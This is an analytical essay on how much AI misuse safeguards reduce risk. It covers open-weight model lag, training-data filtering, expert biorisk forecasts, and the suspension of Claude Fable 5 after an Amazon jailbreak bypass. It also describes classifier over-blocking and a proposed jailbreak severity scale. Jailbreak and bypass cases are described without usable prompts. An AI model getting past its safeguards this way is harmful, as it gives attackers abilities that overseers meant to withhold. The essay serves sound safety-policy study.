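A safeguard on the best model keeps an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. Developers of closed models can repair a filter or ban a user at any time, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this settles the dispute over restricting access to models that are very good at hacking.

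That conclusion depends on how long a new ability stays dangerous. If attackers would misuse it at a steady rate for *T* months until defenders had adapted, and a safeguard blocks a share *e* of that misuse during a lag of *L* months, then:

share of added harm removed = e × L ÷ T

If *e* is 90%, the lag is six months and the dangerous period is 24 months, the safeguard removes 22.5% of the added harm. With a three-month lag, it removes about 11%. The 90% applies only during the lag, so a developer who reported that figure alone would overstate how much harm the safeguard prevents over the whole period.

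The formula doesn't account for what defenders do during the lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. Suppose they spend it finding and fixing flaws, and so finish adapting after 18 months instead of 24. The safeguard and the repairs together then remove 47.5% of the added harm, more than twice as much as the safeguard removes if defenders don't use the time to prepare. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that repairs must also reach users quickly, because a fix that is public for weeks before users receive it can help an attacker more than it helps them.

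Delaying an attacker by months probably helps defenders more in hacking than in biology. A software company can repair a serious flaw within days of learning about it. Making sellers of custom-made DNA screen their orders takes legislation, and stockpiling vaccines takes years, so a six-month delay gives a government little chance to finish either.

Looking at one ability at a time also understates the effect of the lag. Closed models keep improving, so attackers who rely on open models stay several months behind for as long as developers guard each new model. If the harm that attackers could add with the best model doubled every year, a constant six-month lag would keep that harm 29% lower, and a three-month lag would keep it 16% lower. These figures assume that the safeguards on closed models hold completely and that attackers adopt new models as soon as they appear. We can't tell from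 the Talos logs whether attackers adopt them that quickly.

Safeguards might also lengthen the lag. Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking relative to its general ability, and The Decoder, a news site, suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of doing so. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's output would contain few answers to them, and a model trained on that output would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. If so, Anthropic's filters have made Kimi K3 somewhat worse at hacking, even though attackers can avoid those filters by switching to it.

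The effect, if real, doesn't seem to have lasted. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. A version of its successor, ready about three months after K3's weights were due to be released, solved 90.5%. Moonshot then decided that this level of capability was too high to release openly.

### Safeguards that stay with a downloaded model

Developers can filter requests, monitor use and ban users only if they control the computers that run the model, so they lose these safeguards once anyone can download it. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Developers who publish weights can therefore only try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

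*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biological threats. The researchers trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to such threats filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then acted as attackers, trying to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times better than safeguards added after the main training.

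Filtering makes a bypass harder, and its protection doesn't depend on the developer's continued attention. An attacker has to collect a large amount of specialist text and train the model on it, and someone able to do that is not much of a novice. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Filtering therefore protects better against a person who doesn't know what to look for than against one who has the right papers and wants help understanding them. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion, and a model of that size may be able to infer some of what the filter removed.

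Moonshot tried something similar for hacking when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and later training exercises while keeping general coding skills. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Measuring marginal risk reduction requires this kind of comparison.

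| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But that 9.5-point loss was much smaller than the 47.7-point gain since Kimi K3, so someone who switched from Kimi K3 to the new model still gained hacking ability overall.

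The cuts are even less useful because attackers can switch to a rival model. An attacker choosing an open-weight model purely by this score would take DeepSeek's, at 85.7%. Without the cuts, he would have taken Moonshot's Kimi, at 90.5%. The cuts therefore lowered the best score available to him by 4.8 points, about half the 9.5 points they took off Kimi's score. If DeepSeek had made a similar cut, both companies' cuts would have been more useful.

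Moonshot said it aimed not to advance the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. By these numbers it succeeded, but the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so a company that follows this rule can then remove less hacking ability from its own. The same problem arises when developers judge their models by the risk they add beyond that of competitors' models.

Filtering out hacking may be harder than filtering out biology. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit it, and a model that keeps its general coding ability keeps many of those skills. A biology filter can remove specialist texts that few ordinary users would miss. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, since one used small research models and the other a commercial model hundreds of times larger. Moonshot's scores also don't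 measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore with further training, which was the main question O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested.

### How many attackers give up

Hardly any public data show how many attackers give up, partly because "giving up" can mean two things. Attackers may abandon the attack, or they may abandon only the AI and return to their earlier methods, with whatever chance of success those gave them. In both cases, the developer sees only that the account has become inactive. The developer sees the same thing when an attacker moves to a competitor.

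Developers' threat reports describe what attackers did with a model before the company stopped them. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of users who broke its rules. This shows that its monitoring catches people, but not whether they stopped trying afterwards. No developer appears to publish the share of banned users who abandon their plans or the share who return under another name, though the second would be easier to estimate.

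People the safeguards deter from trying at all are even harder to count, because they leave no account to study. So there are no data to replace Clymer and colleagues' assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

In the table at the start of the section, the safeguard's effect ranges from 17% to 67%, mostly because the share of attackers who give up ranges from 5% to 60%. No published figure rules out either end of that range. A developer who reports a single number for risk reduction has chosen a point in it, probably without saying so.

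There is better evidence that many attackers carry on. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

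These attackers had switched models or paid to get around access limits, which fits the first two columns of the table. But an agency that investigates attacks sees only people who went ahead, just as Talos sees only people who left logs. Even if safeguards had deterred nine in ten would-be attackers, the agency would see the same behavior in the remaining tenth.

Criminals may buy resold access because bans and identity checks make it risky to sign up themselves, in which case the safeguards are making misuse harder. Or they may buy stolen access because it is cheaper than paying the developer, and would do so even if there were no safeguards. Axios's account of the Talos findings gives some support to the second explanation, since it describes attackers using compromised accounts instead of paying for their own computing.

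Unskilled people seem most likely to give up. The man with the hijacked TVs depended on the model for nearly everything. If it had refused at the start, he might have failed, or he might just as easily have found an uncensored model within an hour. Skilled attackers have more alternatives and more reason to persist, so safeguards probably reduce harm by less than they reduce the number of attackers.

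Zhang, Knight and colleagues argue that a determined user who gets a plain refusal knows to look elsewhere, and that plausible but wrong answers might delay him for longer. But people flagged by mistake would get wrong answers too. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of other users, about 111 innocent people would receive false answers for every attacker who did. Some of them would be scientists or doctors who might act on those answers.

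Researchers could study these choices directly by giving paid participants a harmless hacking exercise and access to a guarded model, an open-weight model and ordinary tools. They would pay participants something even if they stopped early. Recording what each person did after a refusal would yield all three shares for that group, though volunteers have less at stake than criminals and no reason to fear the police. Developers could also track how often banned users' devices and payment details reappear. Investigators who follow criminal markets could record the price of resold access over time. If that price rose after a developer tightened its bans, while the ordinary subscription price stayed the same, the rise would be one of the few signs from outside the company that its safeguards cost attackers money.

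## Whether experts can supply the numbers

Nobody has counted how many attackers give up, so anyone who models misuse has to ask experts to estimate this and many other quantities. Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates about hacking, and Clymer and colleagues propose asking them how long attackers would keep trying. Researchers can compare some of the hacking estimates with records of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no such records, because the number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted in modern times is effectively zero. Experts who estimate how much AI raises the risk of these attacks therefore have to compare hypothetical attacks with AI to hypothetical attacks without it.

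### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. It covered 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

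| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

The package removes 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, or 68% of the total risk. AI had added 0.95 points, so the package removes about 89% of the added risk. However, AI filters may account for very little of this reduction.

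The package requires that the most capable models stay closed, that AI companies protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies make sellers of custom-made DNA screen their customers and orders. The Institute's summary gives only the combined effect. Suppose the two AI measures together multiply the risk by 0.8 and screening multiplies it by 0.4. The risk then falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as the experts predicted. It would fall by the same amount if the AI measures multiplied it by 0.4 and screening by 0.8. The AI measures alone would remove 26% of the added risk in the first case and 79% in the second. Part of that reduction would come from the ban on open weights. No such ban exists, so attackers can still switch to an open-weight model.

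Screening also makes the 89% hard to interpret because it hinders people who don't use AI. If screening alone would halve the baseline, from 0.3% to 0.15%, AI still adds 0.25 percentage points with the package in place, so the package removes 74% of what AI adds rather than 89%.

The figure also comes from comparing three medians, and each median may belong to a different person. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

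| Expert | Baseline | With AI | With AI and safeguards | Cut in added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| B | 0.2% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 90% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

The medians match the real survey's, so they imply that the safeguards remove 89% of the added risk. But two of the three experts expect the safeguards to remove only half of it.

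Individual estimates also vary widely, which a median doesn't show. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey for the same institute. In it, 77 people answered a similar question that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those quartiles correspond to five and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

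### Two tests of the forecasters

An event with a 0.3% chance each year happens about once every 330 years on average, so nobody will find out soon which forecasters are right. Researchers can only check their forecasts on related questions that have already been settled.

One such question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants in the 2025 survey thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

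This error affects the risk estimates too. The median expert had said that an AI this good at the test would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey months after o3 passed the test, and the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. My best explanation is that the first group imagined a more capable AI than the one that passed.

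A policy that links passing a test to a particular level of risk depends on forecasts like these, which may not hold once a real model has passed.

The other question had the opposite result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), mostly from the non-profit Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone, without protocols, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

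Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the results in advance. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | ×1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | ×2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | ×2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | ×0.8 |

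The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much AI helps with a particular step in an attack, and this result is some evidence that they can. But the virologists, who overestimated novices on both rates, came closest on the implied effect of AI. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy, so it would be premature to stop asking virologists.

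The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, either, because so few people finished that the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the effect on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62).

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers became noticeably narrower. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence can build consensus. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, which may explain the narrowing, because people tend to move towards the group whether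 or not it is right. A comparison group that saw only the trial result would have separated the two effects.

The respondents also agreed closely about what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would find. The middle half of their forecasts for the group with AI ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. That looks overconfident. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models of mid-2025 had often given them wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat could turn out very differently.

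Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Moving every estimate in the same direction would therefore not correct both errors.

### Finding the premise in dispute

Modellers can reply that experts will disagree anyway, and that explicit numbers at least reveal what they disagree about. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, shows how this works. It covers one threat, an individual or a group of up to five people who make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

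expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also do it in the real world without being stopped. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

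Righetti then supposes that AI enables ten more in every hundred science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning the attack. The table multiplies his central estimates for three groups of people. His full simulation gives similar totals, 0.15% without such an AI and 1.05% with it. The last column leaves out his assumption that AI would double the share of people without a relevant PhD who try.

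| Group | Annual risk of an epidemic now | With AI | With AI, if no more people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 0.34% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.69% |

Nearly half of the added risk depends on the assumption that more people would try. Righetti argues that people who expect to succeed are more likely to make the attempt. One of his reviewers also considered assuming more attempts, but decided it was too speculative. The model lets them trace their disagreement to this assumption instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous. They could agree completely about the laboratory work and still differ by almost a factor of two in how much risk AI adds.

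Research could settle disputes over *L*, because a laboratory trial can measure it. Active Site's trial came close to doing so. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of ten percentage points. The trial found a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from roughly ten points worse to seven points better, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached his threshold. The trial was shorter than the one he describes and used an easier stand-in for influenza, which if anything should have made success more likely. No trial can measure *R*, because nobody can recruit a sample of future terrorists. Righetti counts *R* among the weakest inputs.

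Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own range for each input. Each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For some inputs, two reviewers' ranges didn't overlap, so at least one range must miss the true value. The reviewers were also less certain about consequences than about skills. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

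The reviewers' median estimates of the annual risk, 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, were close to Righetti's. But they had read his reasoning and estimates first, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The Institute's 2025 survey produced a fairly close baseline of 0.3%, but it isn't an independent check either, because he used some of its answers as inputs. He suspects his own baseline is lower partly because he left out laboratory accidents.

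Righetti also estimates how long attackers persist, a distribution that Clymer and colleagues' method needs but doesn't supply. He drew on past terrorist plots and the 2025 survey, and did a rough check against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of the people who put in at least a month, he estimates that about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year, so the share still working halves each time the project's length doubles.

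In the earlier worked example, success takes 60 days with an unguarded model, 80 with safeguards and 120 without AI. Under this rule, the safeguards remove 50% of the added risk, compared with 51% under the original assumption about patience. If a universal jailbreak takes one day to find, they still remove only 3%. The estimate is very uncertain, since Righetti's range for the share of people who keep trying for a year runs from 2% to 30%. But with this estimate, it looks unlikely that everyone gives up at the same moment, which is the case in which a safeguard removes either all of the risk or none.

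### Ranking safeguards and certifying them

Expert estimates can be good enough to choose between two safeguards but far too rough to show that a model is safe. Righetti estimates that AI in his scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from about 1,000 to 250,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguard A prevents 95% of these deaths, safeguard B prevents 80%, and a government will accept no more than 1,000 a year. A prevents more deaths than B anywhere in the range, but it would still leave between about 50 and 12,500 a year, so the estimate can't show whether A meets the government's limit.

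| Added deaths a year without safeguards | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (low estimate) | 50 | 200 |
| 12,000 (central estimate) | 600 | 2,400 |
| 250,000 (high estimate) | 12,500 | 50,000 |

A is four times as good as B in every row, because an error in the number of would-be terrorists, or in how deadly an epidemic would be, changes both columns by the same proportion. But the government can't certify A as sufficient, because A meets the limit in two rows and misses it by a factor of more than 12 in the third.

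A ranking can still be wrong if an error affects one safeguard and not the other. Suppose A is a filter on closed models and B is a control on materials that works against everyone. A's 95% reduction then applies only to the harm that comes through closed models, so B is better if more than about 16% of the harm comes through open-weight models. The experts' 0.4% can't be used to make this choice because it applies to the filters and the screening together. To rank them, the Institute would have to publish a separate estimate for each, preferably with the respondents' views on how many attackers would switch to an open-weight model.

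Certifying can also work with rough inputs if the whole range falls on one side of the limit. Righetti concludes that his scenario would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework, which defines that as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nearly all of his range for deaths is above 1,000, so the estimate gives a developer good reason to add safeguards to such a model. Showing that the safeguards are strong enough is much harder. To meet the invented limit of 1,000 deaths, they would have to remove 92% of the added deaths at the central estimate and 99.6% at the high estimate.

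## Whether safeguard ratings lead to better decisions

Companies and governments rarely have a risk estimate good enough to certify a model, but they still have to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They usually rely on a simpler rating, such as a block rate, a test result or a severity score. Critics of partial safeguards fear that a good rating makes people careless. Economists have tested a version of this idea on drivers.

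### Safer cars and faster drivers

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the rules that made American carmakers install seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman found that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. In some of his data, fewer people died inside cars but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose, as one would expect if drivers took more risks because they felt protected, which researchers call risk compensation.

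Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea again in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data on seat belt use in each US state. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. Racing drivers may respond differently. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer.

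An AI company is probably more like the racing driver, because it is trying to beat rivals and weighs the risks deliberately. Some developers write in their policies that better safeguards allow them to release more capable models. Most of the harm from misuse falls on other people, as it did on Peltzman's pedestrians, so a company has less reason than a driver to be careful. But there are too few AI developers to repeat Cohen and Einav's test on them, and no count of AI misuse is as reliable as the count of road deaths.

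Risk compensation doesn't by itself make people worse off. If a filter removes 60% of the harm, a company can let exposure grow 2.5-fold, by releasing a more capable model or giving it to more people, before total harm rises above its level without the filter. A company that knows the 60% figure and wants to keep the risk constant will stop there. If the company wrongly believes the filter removes 90%, it will let exposure grow tenfold, and harm will quadruple. A rating is useful if it brings the company's estimate closer to the truth.

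### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was deliberate risk compensation. In April the company had decided that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws for general release. On June 9 it released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block hacking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as part of the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model, and says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

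According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic ran automated attacks that lasted up to 400 turns and could backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked them. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on a specific task but no universal ones. These results don't measure marginal risk reduction, because Anthropic compared Fable 5 with a different model rather than with Fable 5 without its safeguards. Anthropic also said that most tasks in the automated test were simple and unlike real attacks.

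Amazon researchers then reported a way past the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

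The government gave national security as its reason. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that warnings about the Amazon bypass prompted the order, which was the first to make an AI company restrict access to a model. The newsletter also gives an argument for intervening. Anthropic had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public, so the public relied on the safeguards for protection. If people could easily get past them, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would lead a government to intervene if it came from any other technology.

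Anthropic replied that this bypass gave attackers almost nothing. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and many of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. In terms of the basic formula, the added risk from what the Amazon researchers obtained was close to zero.

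This is good evidence about the flaws in the Amazon report, and outsiders with access to the report could repeat the test. It is weaker evidence about what else the method might have produced, because someone who tried it on harder targets might have found flaws that no other model could find. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities and reached only routine defensive work, but has not published the tests behind that statement.

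Both sides could have been right at different times. Suppose a suspension costs users $5 million a day, and a bypass that reached the model's most dangerous abilities would cause $200 million of harm a day. If there was a 5% chance on June 12 that the Amazon method was such a bypass, the expected harm from leaving the model online was $10 million a day, so suspending it was the better choice. Once tests had reduced the chance to 1%, the expected harm would have been $2 million a day, and the government should have lifted the order. Testing eight other models on a few software flaws should take days at most, but building and testing a new classifier could well take the 18 days that the controls lasted.

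The order was badly matched to the problem. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while blocking a foreign security engineer. It also covered Mythos 5, which never had the full safeguards, so finding a way past them revealed little about that model. Officials may have been more worried about the model's abilities than about the bypass.

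OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 later that month fits this explanation. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar concerns about hacking, before the public could attack its safeguards. If the model's ability was the main concern in both cases, a better safeguard rating might not have changed either decision.

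### What the new classifier cost

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, but informed writers soon overstated it. The Center for AI Safety summarised Anthropic as saying that the new system detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had independently verified the figure. Anthropic's announcement supports neither statement. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and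 new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These errors are small, but critics of safeguard ratings worry about this kind of misreading.

CAISI's verdict is hard to interpret. It covers the old safeguards too, which the Amazon researchers had already bypassed, and the public knows of it only through Anthropic, the company being assessed. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

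Fable 5's filters were already strict before the suspension. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in June that, according to Anthropic, a classifier sent the user to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correctly blocked requests and is an average over all users. People who work in security or biology will have had far more trouble than people who wanted help with a letter. The Resilient Cyber article describes how a classifier moved its writer to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

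False positives also make ratings less reliable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it fell back to Opus 4.8 100% of the time. Anthropic had also planned to limit, without telling users, the model's help with developing advanced AI models, but reversed this within days after complaints. Otherwise, outside testers wouldn't have known when they were testing a deliberately weakened model.

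Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests in this margin bypasses the classifier but doesn't help an attacker. A wider margin leads to more jailbreaks of this kind, so a simple count of successful jailbreaks could make the most cautious developer look the worst.

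Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm is prevented by each additional harmful request it stops. Suppose a service receives a million requests about code each day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Widening the margin lowers the share of harmful requests the service misses from 10% to 5%, but raises the share of legitimate requests it blocks from 2% to 6%. The service then stops 50 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or 800 for each additional harmful request stopped. If an answer from the weaker model costs a legitimate user 50 cents in lost time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than $400 of damage on average.

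A request for working ransomware could easily exceed that. A request that a weaker model would answer equally well falls far short of it, and according to Anthropic, the Amazon technique obtained answers of this kind. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier prevented hardly any misuse and made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Its main benefit was presumably that the government allowed the model to return.

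Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggers for many fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic also reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives on hacking than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published an estimate of the total harm from false positives, including software flaws that went unrepaired.

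### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

According to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Consistent with this, AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined. If every model has a bypass, officials learn little from hearing that someone has found one, and they need to know how serious it is.

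Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early version just after Fable 5 returned, in which an assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
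| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | A single software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

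The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples: a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

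Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule reduces the risk of underrating a jailbreak but produces more false alarms. If the true level is 2 and the calculation is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 3, assessors who correct every underestimate but can't correct overestimates will give an average of 2.33. The rule also gives limited protection against a developer that wants a low rating, because the developer can score the four criteria leniently.

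Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero because it would have given attackers something new. If someone gets a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

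By this logic, the Amazon bypass would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, unless an assessor used their discretion to raise the rating. So Anthropic published a scale on which the finding that led to its model's suspension would probably count as informational. This is a good reason to have outsiders check the scoring, but the criterion itself is sound. It is based on what attackers can do with the jailbreak that they couldn't do without it, as any estimate of added risk must be.

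Scoring a jailbreak against other models' abilities can understate the value of fixing several jailbreaks together, though. Suppose five companies' models can all find a certain flaw, and each has a jailbreak that makes it do so. Each jailbreak scores zero because the attacker could use any of the other four models. Yet if all five companies repaired their safeguards, attackers would lose the ability. A score of zero is right only if attackers would still have some other tool after those repairs, such as an open-weight model. A government that wants to know what the five companies could achieve together would need to score the jailbreaks as a group.

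The scale also can't measure a safeguard's marginal risk reduction, because it grades individual failures and doesn't count the attacks that a safeguard stops. A company with one known CJS-3 jailbreak may have better safeguards than a company with none, if nobody has tried hard to break the second company's model. Ten low-level jailbreaks could add up to more risk than one at a higher level. The scores leave out how many people would use a jailbreak and how much damage each of them could do, although ease and discoverability roughly indicate the number of users.

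Adding the scores can mislead too. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, so a total makes sense if a point multiplies harm by the same amount on every criterion, but nothing in the draft establishes this. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies harm by ten and a point on any other criterion doubles it. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 0, 2 and 2 on the rest is 25 times as harmful as one that scores 2 on everything, yet both total 8 and get the same level. And because "several times" could mean three or ten, a repair that takes a jailbreak from CJS-4 to CJS-3 might remove 67% of the harm or 90%.

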